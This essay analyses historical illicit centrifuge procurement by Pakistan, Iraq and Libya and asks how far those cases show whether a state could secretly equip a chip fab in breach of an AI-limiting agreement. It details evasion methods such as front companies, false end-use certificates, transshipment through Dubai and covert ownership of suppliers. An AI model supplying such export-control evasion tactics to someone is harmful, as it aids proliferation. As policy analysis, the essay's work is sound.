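# Illicit centrifuge procurement networks and what they suggest about covertly equipping a chip fab

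## What a centrifuge plant and a chip factory have to buy

Illicit procurement means buying restricted goods by deceiving the firms that sell them or the governments that license the sales. The best-known cases involve gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that separate uranium isotopes. From the 1970s on, Pakistan, Iraq, Libya and Iran bought centrifuge designs, special steel, bearings or electronics through middlemen, and investigators eventually exposed most of the networks. Other states have used similar means to get the machines that make computer chips. Advanced AI runs on advanced chips, so an international agreement to limit AI would probably have to limit who makes them, and a state that wanted to break the agreement might try to equip a chip factory, or fab, secretly. Whether the centrifuge cases are a good guide to such an attempt depends first on what the two kinds of plant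 contain.

### Uranium enrichment

About 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction, and nearly all the rest is the heavier uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors need roughly 3 to 5 percent, while bombs typically use about 90 percent. A centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas inside a cylinder called the rotor. The heavier isotope drifts towards the wall, and the machine draws off two streams, one of them very slightly richer in uranium-235. A single centrifuge achieves little, so a plant pipes thousands together in chains called cascades. The same machines can make reactor fuel or bomb material, so the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires members without nuclear weapons to declare their nuclear material and let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check it.

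Most of what the plant needs goes into the centrifuges. The rotor has to survive great stress, so programmes look for maraging steel, a very strong alloy, or other strong, light materials. The rotor turns on a bottom bearing, and ring magnets steady it at the top. Frequency converters supply the motor with current at the frequency that sets its speed. Pumps, valves and pressure gauges keep air out of the casings and monitor the gas. A state that makes its own centrifuges also needs precision machine tools and designs.

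Nearly all of these are dual-use items, goods with both civilian and weapons uses. Maraging steel also goes into aircraft forgings, cannon and transmission shafts, according to exportcontrols.info, a website on illicit nuclear trade. It is harder to claim a civilian use for designs, and drawings alone are seldom enough. In the late 1980s Iraq got help from Walter Busse, Bruno Stemmler and Karl Heinz Schaab, three experts who had worked for a German subcontractor of Urenco, the European enrichment company. They supplied classified drawings, named suppliers, and taught the Iraqis what exportcontrols.info calls "tricks of the trade" for testing and running the machines. Such tacit knowledge is learned through practice, not from manuals. With it, Iraq came close within a few years to making centrifuges and assembling a small cascade.

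### Inside a leading-edge fab

A fab makes chips in patterned layers on thin discs of silicon called wafers. Deposition tools lay down a very thin film of material, lithography machines use light to print the circuit pattern onto a sensitive coating, and etch tools cut that pattern into the film. Ion implanters fire charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts. Other machines heat, clean and polish the wafer, and inspection tools check it for faults. Each wafer repeats many of these steps as the layers build up. Applied Materials, the largest American toolmaker, says the newest type of transistor takes more than 500 process steps, not counting the wiring that connects the transistors.

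Intel planned for about 1,200 tools in the clean room of each of its two newest Arizona fabs, most of them costing millions of dollars each. A typical Intel plant holds another 1,500 pieces of utility equipment, according to Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works*. Very large fabs can have 2,000 process tools, each with some 50 connections for power, gases and other services, according to the trade magazine Semiconductor Digest. Making a single chip takes over a hundred different kinds of machine, according to an appendix to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report from the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Almost every chipmaker buys these machines finished. A centrifuge plant, by contrast, consists mainly of thousands of copies of one machine, which a state can try to make at home from bought materials and parts.

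The machines also make up 70 to 80 percent of the capital cost of an advanced fab, according to *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire, 2025), testimony to Congress by a former White House official who worked on these controls and wants them tightened. Quartz (2026) gives the same range, but both took it from a single analysis by the newsletter Construction Physics. The share was a little lower for Samsung's plant in Taylor, Texas, where machinery was about $11 billion of a $17 billion budget. Lithography accounts for about a fifth of the total cost of a plant. The most expensive machines do lithography with extreme ultraviolet light (EUV lithography), which the most advanced chips require, and ASML of the Netherlands is their only commercial maker. Quartz puts the price of ASML's newest model at about $380 million and of the previous generation at about $183 million, and a fab needs several.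 Each one has more than 100,000 parts and, by McGuire's account, takes three Boeing 747s to ship.

Intel estimates that building a fab takes 600,000 cubic metres of concrete, 6,000 construction workers and three to five years. A large fab can draw as much as 100 megawatts of power.

### Who sells the machines

Chipmakers spent $136.2 billion on manufacturing equipment in 2025, according to TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025*. ASML led with $27.5 billion in revenue. The rest of the top five were Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA of the United States and Tokyo Electron of Japan. The House Select Committee on the CCP estimated from 2024 sales that these five companies hold 80 to 85 percent of the market.

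Concentration is usually higher within each type of tool. Where available, the table below uses 2024 shares by the supplier's home country from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. For ion implanters and inspection tools, it lists only the leading firms. Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, which uses data from around 2021, names American firms as the main suppliers of implanters, and Applied Materials' *Logic Master Class* (2026) still ranks the company first in that market.

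| Tool type | What it does | Leading firms | Share of sales, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | Prints the circuit pattern | ASML; Nikon and Canon (Japan) | Netherlands 79%, Japan 17% |
| Dry etch | Cuts the pattern into the layers | Lam Research, Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron | US 59%, Japan 29%, China 11% |
| Deposition | Lays down thin films | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | US 61%, Japan 15%, Netherlands 11%, China 7% |
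| Polishing | Flattens the wafer | Applied Materials; Hwatsing (China) | US 60%; China about 11% in 2023 |
| Ion implantation | Changes how the silicon conducts | Applied Materials | Mostly US |
| Inspection and measurement | Finds faults, checks dimensions | KLA, Applied Materials | Mostly US |

McGuire goes further and credits the five big firms with 100 percent of the advanced tools for lithography, etch and deposition, which is probably too strong for etch. Lin notes that AMEC, a Chinese firm, makes etchers that Taiwan's TSMC, the world's leading contract chipmaker, uses on its 7- and 5-nanometre production lines, though not for the finest features. (These "nodes" are labels for generations of chip technology, and smaller is newer.) Between 2019 and 2024, China's share of deposition tools rose from 2 to 7 percent, and its share of etch and cleaning tools rose from under 3 to almost 9.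 These are shares of revenue, much of it from tools for older chips, and CSET warns against reading them as a measure of what a company can build. China still had less than 1 percent of atomic layer deposition, the most demanding kind of deposition, and gained almost no share in lithography.

A state shut out of this market could replace a growing number of the tools with Chinese ones, but not yet all of them at the leading edge. McGuire judged in November 2025 that a fab with only Chinese equipment would probably reach the 90-nanometre node, a technology that chipmakers first sold in 2004.

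A fab still depends on the toolmaker after it buys a machine. Toolmakers install what they sell, keep engineers at customers' sites and supply upgrades. McGuire argues that without ASML's servicing, China probably could not keep running the Dutch lithography machines it already owns. A fab also needs a constant supply of gases, chemicals and short-lived parts.

### How export controls work

An export control bars a firm from sending certain goods abroad without a government licence. The exporter tells the licensing office what the goods are, who will receive them and how they will be used, and often attaches an end-user certificate, a signed statement from the buyer about the recipient and the use. The main nuclear supplier states coordinate their control lists through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which added dual-use items in 1992, after inspectors found how much Iraq had bought. Buyers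 can still look for these goods in states outside the group, or in member states whose laws have gaps.

Chip tools have no comparable system backed by a treaty and inspectors. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan each run their own rules, aimed chiefly at China. Some restrict particular machines. Since 2019 the Dutch government has not let ASML send EUV machines to anyone in China. Others restrict particular buyers. Selling US-controlled goods to organisations on the US Entity List requires a licence, and in 2020 the United States added SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, to the list. Others restrict how tools are used. Since October 2022 American firms have not been allowed to ship any tool, even an old one, to a Chinese fab that makes advanced chips, and American citizens have not been allowed to service the equipment there. The United States also claims authority over some foreign-made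 tools that contain American technology, though it has exempted key allies from that rule.

Allied rules had not caught up when McGuire testified in late 2025. Dutch and Japanese firms could still sell China certain machines for lithography with deep ultraviolet light, the generation before EUV, and could still service tools at advanced Chinese fabs. Under rules of this kind, whether a sale is legal can depend on which Chinese company will end up with the machine, so a restricted buyer has an obvious reason to order under another name.

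### How a procurement network works

Iraq's network of the 1980s is an unusually good example of the method because Iraqi declarations to the IAEA, a British government inquiry and German court cases revealed much of it after the 1991 Gulf War. This account follows exportcontrols.info.

Illicit centrifuge procurement began with front companies, which buy in their own name to hide the real customer. Anees Mansour Wadi, an Iraqi expatriate, set up such companies across Europe, and any of them could be named as the end user on paperwork. One, the Technology Engineering Group in Britain, bought 75 items for Iraq's enrichment programmes for about £1.25 million. A. Q. Khan, who ran Pakistan's centrifuge programme, used offshore companies for the same purpose and said they charged commissions of 15 to 25 percent.

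Later Iraq bought suppliers. In July 1987 a Baghdad trading company, Al Arabi, secretly bought a half stake in H+H Metalform, a German firm in financial trouble, and Iraq met its three centrifuge experts through H+H. Iraqi-controlled firms also acquired Matrix Churchill, a leading British maker of machine tools. German prosecutors learned of the H+H stake only in the early 1990s, by accident. Such ownership is very hard to detect from outside because the firm named on the export form is a real manufacturer with an established history.

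The network also relied on false end uses. Iraq had just come out of a long war with Iran, and its buyers said their orders were for rebuilding civilian industry. Many suppliers needed the business and asked no further questions. An Iraqi centrifuge expert later said the approach to new suppliers was to build confidence, ask for a few samples and then a few more, and never rush into a contract.

Procurement networks also used transshipment, sending goods through another country to hide where they were going. Iraq wanted 100 tonnes of maraging steel. A French dealer could not get a licence to export it, so he introduced the Iraqis to Muzhar Malik, a Pakistani middleman in Britain, who ordered the steel from the Austrian firm Boehler. It left Antwerp in May and June 1989, was unloaded in Dubai and went on by road to Iraq. Malik and Boehler officials seem to have described it as "tool steel",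 although a loophole in Austrian law meant that the sale needed no licence. Boehler apparently made the sale believing that the buyer was Pakistan, which was itself enriching uranium.

Money did not guarantee usable parts. Ring magnets that a British associate obtained from China were poor, and the embargo that followed Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 seems to have kept the main replacement order, routed from Austria through Singapore and Jordan, from arriving.

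### Hiding the customer and hiding the plant

In July 1989 an Iraqi team went to China and offered to buy a magnet factory for about £5.7 million if China would help with centrifuges. The Chinese side said it was willing, provided the IAEA was part of the deal. The Iraqis dropped the request because they wanted the centrifuges in a plant that no inspector knew about.

A procurement network can hide who the customer is or what the goods are for, even when other states know about the plant. American officials know about SMIC's most advanced fab, for example, and the evasion that the House Select Committee on the CCP describes consists of newer companies, not yet restricted, buying what restricted ones could not. A network can also hide the plant's existence. A hidden fab here means one that other states do not know exists, as opposed to a known fab that breaks export rules.

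At a known fab, officials can compare the machines inside with the licences on file, and a toolmaker's engineers may be on the factory floor. Investigators looking for a hidden plant have no site to visit, and its purchases may be their only lead. Proliferating states therefore buy through offshore firms, largely to keep customs and intelligence agencies from connecting the orders and inferring that a plant exists.

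Buying for a hidden fab would probably be more visible than buying for a hidden centrifuge plant. Iraq could spread its orders over many firms, some of them small and short of cash, and no seller had to see a whole centrifuge. A fab's builder would have to buy finished machines from a handful of very large companies, which expect to install and maintain what they sell. ASML sold only 44 EUV machines in 2024, so each is fairly easy to account for.

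Chipmakers in many countries, however, buy these tools for lawful reasons, whereas an order for centrifuge-grade steel is suspicious by itself. ASML sold 300 new lithography systems of all types in 2025, most of them for ordinary commercial fabs, so an order for one more from a plausible company would not look odd.

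## Pakistan: how A.Q. Khan got designs, steel and parts

Pakistan started buying centrifuge parts in Europe in 1975, about a decade before Iraq did. It was better placed than Iraq, which had to look for foreign experts, because a Pakistani citizen already worked inside the European centrifuge programme.

### Khan in the Netherlands

In May 1972, Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had studied in West Berlin, Delft and Leuven, joined the Amsterdam engineering firm FDO, a subcontractor to the Dutch partner in Urenco. Within a week he was visiting Urenco's plant at Almelo, without official clearance but with his employers' consent, according to Laufer's *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (2005). India tested a nuclear explosive in May 1974, and that September Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, to offer his help.

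Late that year Urenco's Dutch partner asked Khan to translate documents on the newer German centrifuges, which gave him 16 days with the documents unsupervised. He took papers home, where his wife helped translate them, and he asked colleagues to photograph drawings. Some of this comes from a British government file summarised in *Part 1* (2021), a post on a website of non-proliferation archives. Nothing in the file suggests that Khan took the job to spy. The three Urenco governments were supposed to approve access for any outsider, and a Dutch security officer who had not told them about Khan had to retire.

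FDO moved Khan off centrifuge work in October 1975, as Dutch officials grew worried about him. In December he left for Pakistan with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 companies that supplied centrifuge parts and materials. It is unclear how much of Urenco's most advanced design, the 4-M, he obtained. According to *Urenco/UCN Almelo*, a page on the Dutch nuclear energy website Kernenergie in Nederland, Dutch officials concluded in July 1979 that he had obtained parts of it, but the government's public report did not mention this.

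The supplier list was probably about as useful as the drawings. A drawing specifies a part, but a country with little advanced industry also has to find someone who can make it. Urenco had already found suppliers with the right machines and experience, and a buyer who knew exactly what to order from them did not have to explain much. Khan said in a 1999 interview, which exportcontrols.info cites, that his programme depended mainly on purchasing. The purchasing began before he returned to Pakistan. In August 1975 S. A. Butt, a physicist at Pakistan's embassy in Belgium, approached a Dutch company about frequency converters.

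### Tubes, frequency converters, vacuum equipment and magnets

The largest known Dutch sale was of maraging steel tubes. Van Doorne Transmissie, a manufacturer in Tilburg, shipped 6,200 of them to Pakistan between November 1976 and September 1979, according to *Project Butter Factory* (Slijper, 2007), a study by a Dutch arms-trade campaigner. Customs officers at Amsterdam's airport stopped another 300 in September 1979 because the paperwork did not match the contents of the boxes.

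The company said that the order had come through Pakistan's embassy in Bonn, that it had acted openly, and that anyone could order such tubes anywhere. According to *The Khan Affair* (1980), a declassified cable from the U.S. Embassy in The Hague, a Dutch official admitted to American diplomats that steel tubing did not generally need an export licence, but said traders were expected to apply for one if they saw a possible nuclear use. The Dutch economics ministry had known about the deal from the start and had warned the company, but took no serious action until 1979.

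Henk Slebos, a Dutch metallurgist who had been at university with Khan, arranged further work on the tubes. A Dutch metalworking firm that supplied Urenco had dismissed him in 1976 after complaints that he kept turning up in places where he had no reason to be. Slebos asked his former boss there, Nico Zondag, to treat a tube and showed him centrifuge drawings. Zondag refused, reported him, and in April 1977 gave a statement with an officer of the Dutch security service present. The service decided not to investigate. Slebos took the tubes to Calorstat, a French subcontractor of Urenco, where two visiting Urenco employees happened to see them in February 1979.

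Britain had a similar problem with frequency converters, which British documents call inverters. In 1976 officials learned that Pakistan wanted to buy some from Emerson, an American company with a British factory, supposedly for an ordnance works in Rawalpindi. They suspected the converters were for a centrifuge plant but found no way under British law to stop the sale. When a second enquiry arrived, the British embassy in Washington asked whether American rules covered such equipment. *UK Inquiry on Exports of Inverters to Pakistan*, a State Department memo dated 28 March 1978 (Locke, 1978), records the American reply, which was that the United States had no information that Pakistan was working on centrifuge enrichment. Laufer dates Pakistan's first enrichment of uranium to a week after the memo.

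An anonymous source, believed to be the Israeli secret service, then tipped off a British MP about the Emerson order, according to the anti-nuclear group WISE International. Emerson refused to give up the £1.25 million contract, according to a press report in a Foreign Office file, *Page 130 from FCO 372113* (2023). Britain began to require licences for frequency converters on 9 November 1978. The MP Frank Allaun later told Parliament that by then a third of the order had gone to Pakistan and the rest was sitting finished in the factory (Hansard, 1979).

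The ban may not have mattered much. Pakistan already had similar units from an earlier contract and engineers trained to repair them. It also had enough information to get an ordinary electronics manufacturer to build more, according to *Pages 125-129 from FCO 372113* (2023).

In late 1976 and early 1977, Pakistani buyers also asked Dutch firms for vacuum valves and pumps, rotor parts and a complete centrifuge. Dutch officials said the firms had supplied nothing, according to the U.S. Embassy in The Hague's *US-Dutch Bilateral on Pakistan Nuclear Program* (1979). But by 1979 FDO, Khan's former employer, had Pakistani orders for vacuum and measuring equipment worth 1.3 million guilders (about €600,000). Its sales manager had been to Pakistan three times and had briefed the Dutch security service before and after each trip. According to Albright and Hinderstein's *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan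 and Future Proliferation Networks* (2005), the German vacuum company Leybold Heraeus was another major supplier to Pakistan's programme, and also supplied Iraq, Iran and South Africa before it reformed in the early 1990s.

In the mid-1990s a Chinese state company sold Khan's laboratory about 5,000 ring magnets for its centrifuges' top bearings. The United States found out, but in 1996 decided against sanctions after China promised not to help nuclear facilities that the IAEA does not inspect. Pakistan did not need to trick anyone to get the magnets, and Western export controls could not have stopped the sale.

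### From parts to materials and machines

In November 1978 Britain and the United States began a joint campaign to close the gaps in export controls. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list did not yet include dual-use items, so the two governments had to persuade other suppliers to block sales case by case. By August 1981 American diplomats had made about 300 formal approaches to stop particular sales, according to the National Security Archive's *Early Phase of Campaign Brought U.S.-Pakistani Relations to Their "Lowest Ebb"* (2011), a collection of declassified documents. The campaign blocked rotors from Switzerland and bellows, flexible parts used in some rotors, from France, though 1,000 bellows had already got through. West Germany stopped exporting frequency converters only after repeated requests.

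Richard Williamson, an official at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, explained the aim in a 1981 report. Pakistan was short of engineers, so every part it had to make itself would delay it. Pakistan did begin to buy more equipment for making parts. In late 1983 three special machines from the Swiss firm Schaublin left Hamburg for Karachi, addressed to a cover company in Islamabad. The Dutch government later refused Slebos a licence for a Japanese lathe because it suspected the named buyer, Punjab Fertilizer, was a front for the nuclear programme. Within months, according to Slebos's lawyer, Punjab Fertilizer had bought two identical machines directly from Japan.

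Pakistan also turned to unfinished goods. By 1987 international controls specifically covered maraging steel tubes, while a plain bar of the same steel needed an American licence only if the exporter had reason to know it was for uranium enrichment. As late as 2001 Slebos sent Pakistan 10,000 part-finished pieces for centrifuge bottom bearings, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Slebos Bottom Bearing Preforms* (2006), though a Dutch court acquitted him of the charge over that shipment.

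A fab's builder would gain much less from such a switch, because it has to buy most of its machines finished.

### The Pervez case

Arshad Pervez, a Pakistani-born Canadian, ran a small import-export business in Toronto that dealt in things like pillows, food and lumber. In October 1986 he tried to buy a very expensive grade of maraging steel, one with few buyers, from Carpenter Technology, a specialty steelmaker in Pennsylvania. The order was for about 25 tonnes, worth some $260,000, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *United States v. Arshad Pervez, Criminal Number 87-00283, Exhibit List* (1987).

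His client was Inam Ul-Haq, a Pakistani brigadier who ran a Lahore company called Multinational. American officials came to regard the company as a purchasing agent for Khan, according to the National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013). In 1985 its buyers had sought aluminium tubes in West Germany.

The Commerce Department had already told Carpenter not to make this steel for Pakistan, so a Carpenter representative named Tomley reported the enquiry to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the US Customs Service, according to the Third Circuit's 1989 appeal ruling, *United States of America v. Arshad Z. Pervez*. Customs told him to send Pervez a price. In November, Tomley went to Toronto to meet Pervez with John New, a customs agent who posed as a Carpenter marketing analyst.

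Pervez said at various times that the steel was for a Pakistani space agency, a university research project, rocket motors, compressors and turbines, or anti-tank weapons. New told him that a payment to the licensing officer might be needed. Pervez offered $5,000, later tried to reduce it to $3,000, and in January 1987 paid $1,000 to a second agent posing as the official. The next day Tomley told Pervez over dinner that he believed the steel was for Pakistan's enrichment plant, and by New's account Pervez nodded.

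About a month later Pervez mailed Tomley two end-use statements saying the steel was for turbines and compressors. Multinational had told him to invent any use that would satisfy the Americans. The Commerce Department issued a fake licence in March. Pervez then told New that his buyer also wanted beryllium, a metal used in nuclear weapons. Agents arrested him in July, when he drove to Philadelphia to arrange the first shipment.

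At Pervez's trial, two experts from the Oak Ridge nuclear laboratory testified that the steel had to be for centrifuges. A defence metallurgist replied that it had other uses, according to *Pervez Trial Status* (Schwartz, 1987), a State Department lawyer's notes of a talk with the prosecutor. One of Pervez's notebooks contained the words "my expert is procurement manager for nuclear plant".

In December 1987 the jury convicted Pervez on five of eight counts and acquitted him of bribery, for which he had claimed entrapment. The law on that defence then changed, and in 1989 the appeals court ordered a new trial on two counts. In 1990 prosecutors accepted a plea on the beryllium charge, and Pervez went free after 32 months in prison. The plea was guilty according to the Los Angeles Times' *Exporter Pleads Guilty in Nuclear Case*, but no contest according to documents published by the National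 Security Archive.

Tomley had less to go on than Zondag had in 1977. Zondag had seen centrifuge drawings and knew that Slebos was working for Pakistan, but his report led nowhere. The American officials had a law they could use, agents who could run a sting, and a company they had already warned. In the Netherlands, reporting could be risky. In 1982 a Dutch dealer named Van Belle became suspicious of an order from Slebos for depleted uranium and contacted the Israeli embassy in Brussels. The authorities stopped the cargo but put only Van Belle on trial.

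Nobody knows how many suppliers kept quiet. Slebos said he had used "hundreds of European enterprises", according to an article on the news site SpaceWar, and published accounts describe only a few that alerted anyone. Carpenter was also much more likely to notice a strange order than a firm that sells pumps or oscilloscopes to thousands of buyers, because so few customers bought this grade of steel.

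### Why exposure did not stop the programme

The main facts were public by early 1980, but the buying went on for more than twenty years. In an article for the Washington Institute, the journalist Simon Henderson recalled writing in August 1979 about Peter Griffin, a small-scale British trader who had tried to buy frequency converters for Khan's plant. The Dutch government reported to parliament on Khan in February 1980.

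Courts did little to deter this procurement. A Dutch court sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in prison in 1983, but the verdict was overturned in 1985 because he had not received a proper summons. Prosecutors lost their case against Van Doorne Transmissie in 1984 because they could not prove that the tubes had been developed specifically for centrifuges.

In 1983 Dutch authorities caught Slebos sending an American oscilloscope to Pakistan without a licence. After an appeal he got a suspended sentence and a fine of 20,000 guilders. OPAK Intertrade, a Swiss letterbox company he had set up to resell Philips equipment to one of Khan's front companies, had made a profit of 450,000 guilders in 1981 alone. In 2005 he received his first prison sentence that was not fully suspended, one year with eight months suspended (Slijper, 2005, *Key Khan network middleman convicted*).

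Governments also protected trade. In 1978 West German officials, who did not want to put exports at risk, insisted that their controls were adequate. Slijper thinks that the Dutch and British left Philips alone because prosecuting such a famous company would have been a diplomatic disaster. Dutch warnings to his suppliers hurt Slebos more. Philips stopped dealing with him, and several smaller firms refused or cancelled his orders. Three companies refused to sell him parts that officials feared were for the bomb itself, but the Dutch newspaper NRC Handelsblad later reported that another middleman got some of those parts to Pakistan.

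The United States had the most leverage over Pakistan but had other priorities. It cut off aid in April 1979 over the enrichment plant. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Pakistan became the main route for American help to the Afghan resistance. In 1981 the Reagan administration and Congress waived the nuclear sanctions for Pakistan.

Pervez's arrest put the policy under strain, because a 1985 law required the United States to cut off aid to any government that illegally bought goods for a bomb in the country, directly or through agents. Kenneth Adelman, who headed the arms control agency, wanted to enforce the law. The State Department worried that this would weaken the President's position in talks with the Soviets on Afghanistan. In January 1988 Reagan invoked the law and immediately waived it on grounds of national security. The State Department's intelligence bureau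 had just advised that the network could not exist without "the umbrella of government approval, protection, and funding".

US officials may also have protected the network more directly. Ul-Haq left the United States just before agents could arrest him. Richard Barlow, a former CIA officer, says that senior State Department officials had tipped off Pakistan, according to the Indian outlet Public TV. A record of an August 1987 meeting partly supports his claim. In it, a senior State Department official tells Pakistan's ruler, General Zia, that the department had alerted his government to "an issue here that needed to be addressed urgently".

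Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, says the Americans wanted to follow Khan and learn more, and so talked the Dutch out of arresting him in 1975 and again in 1986. Barlow remembers American diplomats constantly pressing the Dutch to act. Both accounts could be right, since intelligence agencies sometimes want to keep watching someone diplomats want stopped.

It is hard to say how much the controls slowed Pakistan down. Williamson called the effort to block enrichment goods relatively successful, but his own agency had helped run it. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Khan claimed that his buyers "remained a step ahead always" and that the plant had reached 90 percent enrichment by early 1983, though he had his own reasons to boast. By his dates, Pakistan went from its first enrichment to bomb-grade uranium in about five years.

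### How much was theft

In Tweede Kamer's *Affaire-Khan* (2006), a Dutch parliamentary debate, one member called it a fact that Pakistan had the bomb thanks to Khan's spying. An archivist who used to write that Khan "stole" the technology now calls that only part of the picture, because the Dutch themselves put secret documents in front of him (*Part 1*). The Dutch therefore share the blame, but this doesn't change how much Pakistan gained from the documents.

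Another dispute is over what Pakistani engineers contributed. American officials thought little of their ability. In September 1978, five months after Khan's plant first enriched uranium, the State Department described Pakistan's problems in developing centrifuges as "enormous". Robert Gallucci, then a State Department analyst, told the Dutch in 1979 that it was questionable whether Pakistan could cope if its supplies were interrupted. British officials, who had looked more closely at the frequency converters, thought Pakistan could get them copied.

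The British judgement proved more accurate. Pakistan kept enriching uranium after Western governments tightened their controls, and from 1987 Khan's laboratory published technical papers that Laufer takes as proof of competence in centrifuge design and operation.

The Urenco designs probably saved Pakistan years of development, and foreign firms made many of the early parts. But no published account describes the tube makers or trading companies assembling the machines or keeping whole cascades running. Khan's experience at FDO helped, but he was a metallurgist who had worked on one part of the problem. Pakistani engineers had to gain most of the tacit knowledge needed to run an enrichment plant by working with the machines.

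## Libya: an enrichment plant for sale, and how the network was exposed

After Pakistan had a working enrichment plant, Khan kept his supply network and began to sell through it, to Iran from 1987. He later made offers to Iraq, Syria and other states. Albright and Hinderstein think he wanted money and resented Western control of nuclear technology, and that the exports also gave his foreign associates more business. When an offer reached Baghdad in late 1990, Iraqi officials suspected a sting because Pakistan was an American ally, and asked for a sample first.

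Libya was the only customer known to have ordered a whole enrichment plant. Pakistan and Iraq had bought piecemeal, but Khan now offered designs, parts and technical advice in one package. The Council on Foreign Relations' *NONPROLIFERATION* (2005) called this a "one-stop shop".

### Libya's order

Khan first offered Libya centrifuge technology in January 1984. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), which summarizes the agency's investigation in Libya, the official who met him thought Libya lacked the industry and trained people for it and turned him down. Around 1990 Libya bought some drawings and parts but considered them poor value. UN sanctions in 1992 then delayed the rest of the deal, and much of the equipment stayed in storage in Dubai.

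Libya tried again in 1995. In 1997 Khan and B. S. A. Tahir met the head of its nuclear programme in Istanbul. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, had got to know Khan by selling air conditioners to his laboratory and now ran much of the network's business. Libya soon received 20 complete centrifuges of an older type and most of the parts for another 200. In September 2000 it received two samples of a newer type, the P2, which has a maraging steel rotor. It then ordered 5,000 P2s, and later 10,000, with the pumps, piping and drive systems for a whole plant.

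A P2 has roughly 100 different components, so the order came to about a million parts. Albright and Hinderstein estimate that the finished plant could have made enough material for about ten bombs a year. The CIA believed that Khan was charging $100 million. When the Americans later mentioned this figure, the Libyans replied that they had thought the price was $200 million, according to *AQ Khan Redux* (2023), a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI.

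The order grew as Khan was losing his freedom to operate in Pakistan. Pervez Musharraf, the general who seized power there in 1999, ordered the first audits of Khan's laboratory and later removed him as its head. Khan turned to manufacturers in other countries, which made the network larger and easier to spy on.

### Who made what

The table sets out the main suppliers.

| Place | Who | What they supplied | Where it went |
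|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Khan's laboratory | Designs, complete centrifuges | Libya |
| Malaysia | SCOPE, advised by Urs Tinner | Aluminium parts that do not rotate, up to 15% of the total | Dubai, for Libya |
| Turkey | Several workshops | Motors, frequency converters, ring magnets | Libya, through Dubai |
| South Africa | Tradefin | Piping system to feed gas to the centrifuges | Never left the factory |
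| Switzerland | Friedrich and Marco Tinner | Valves; machine tools for SCOPE | Malaysia; the CIA bought some of the valves |
| Spain and Italy | Machinery suppliers | Equipment for a workshop in Libya | Libya, through Dubai |

Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE) had about 30 permanent staff in Shah Alam, near Kuala Lumpur. Its parent was an oil and gas services group whose largest shareholder was the son of Malaysia's prime minister. In 2001 Tahir brought the company a one-off order worth about 13 million ringgit ($3.4 million) for 14 types of aluminium part, supposedly for the oil and gas industry. He also sent it a consultant, Urs Tinner, whose father, the Swiss engineer Friedrich Tinner, had worked with Khan since the 1970s.

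Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004) described how the factory ran. Tinner set up the machines and recommended buying 300 tonnes of aluminium from the Singapore subsidiary of a German company, which needed no licence to sell it. He took back the drawings whenever the staff finished a part, and he erased the copies on the company's computer. He said he was protecting trade secrets, and nobody thought this strange. Between December 2002 and August 2003 SCOPE sent four shipments to a trading company in Dubai, and SCOPE's records did not mention Libya.

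The police concluded that SCOPE's managers did not know what they were making. The police may not have been impartial, since the prime minister's son owned part of the company. But they also showed pictures of the parts to Malaysia's own nuclear experts, who could not tell from the photographs what the parts were for, so it is fairly plausible that a small engineering firm could not tell either.

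The Turkish workshops imported smaller components from Europe and elsewhere, assembled them, and sent them to Dubai under false end-user certificates. Tahir named two Turkish suppliers to the police: Gunas Jireh, who had once worked for Siemens, and Selim Alguadis, an engineer who had reportedly known Khan since the 1980s. Turkey and South Africa both belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and Albright and Hinderstein argue that this helped the network. Other members sold goods to companies in the two countries with almost no checks on the end use, and neither government enforced its own controls properly.

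The South African part of the scheme began over dinner in Dubai in late 1999. Tahir asked Gerhard Wisser, who ran an engineering firm near Johannesburg, whether he could make "certain pipe work systems" for a refinery. Wisser told police that he did not quite believe the story, but he was going through an expensive divorce and Tahir was offering a $1 million commission. He passed the job to Johan Meyer, who owned Tradefin. Both men had worked for the apartheid government's nuclear programme, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*.

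Over the next three years Meyer built a two-storey system of pipes, pumps and valves to feed uranium gas into the centrifuges and collect the product. The drawings from Pakistan were so poor that he called the pile "the beast". His lawyer said Meyer knew the system was for enrichment but not which country it was for, and that he built it in an open part of the factory where any visitor could see it. In May 2003 two men who said they were Egyptians spent a week inspecting it. Workers then took it apart and packed it into 11 shipping containers in the order the buyer would need the pieces. The equipment weighed 200 tons and was worth about $33 million, a third of what the CIA thought Libya was paying in total.

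It is unclear how much of the plant this system would have served. The newspaper put its capacity at 1,000 centrifuges. But according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2004), Libya told inspectors that its engineers had visited another African country and studied supporting equipment for all 10,000.

Libya also bought a machine shop, known as Workshop 1001, to make replacement centrifuges and any parts the network could not deliver. Tahir said Peter Griffin, the British trader who had tried to buy frequency converters for Pakistan in the 1970s, drew up the layout and twice sent Libyan technicians to Spain to learn how to run a lathe. Griffin has denied any dealings with Libya.

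Almost all these goods passed through Dubai, some more than once. Its free zone had few meaningful controls, and Tahir's associates could repackage the goods there and send them on under new paperwork. The IAEA listed 13 countries as sources of parts and equipment. Tahir described the network as a loose group with no formal hierarchy, and Khan dealt with its members one at a time, so few of them could have described the whole plant to an investigator.

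### What Libya still lacked

In January 2004 IAEA inspectors found the P2 parts in Libya still in their boxes. They included no rotating parts, so Libya could not have completed any of the 10,000 machines it had ordered. The network had shipped about 500 tons of equipment to Libya by then, and nearly all of it was useless without the rotors.

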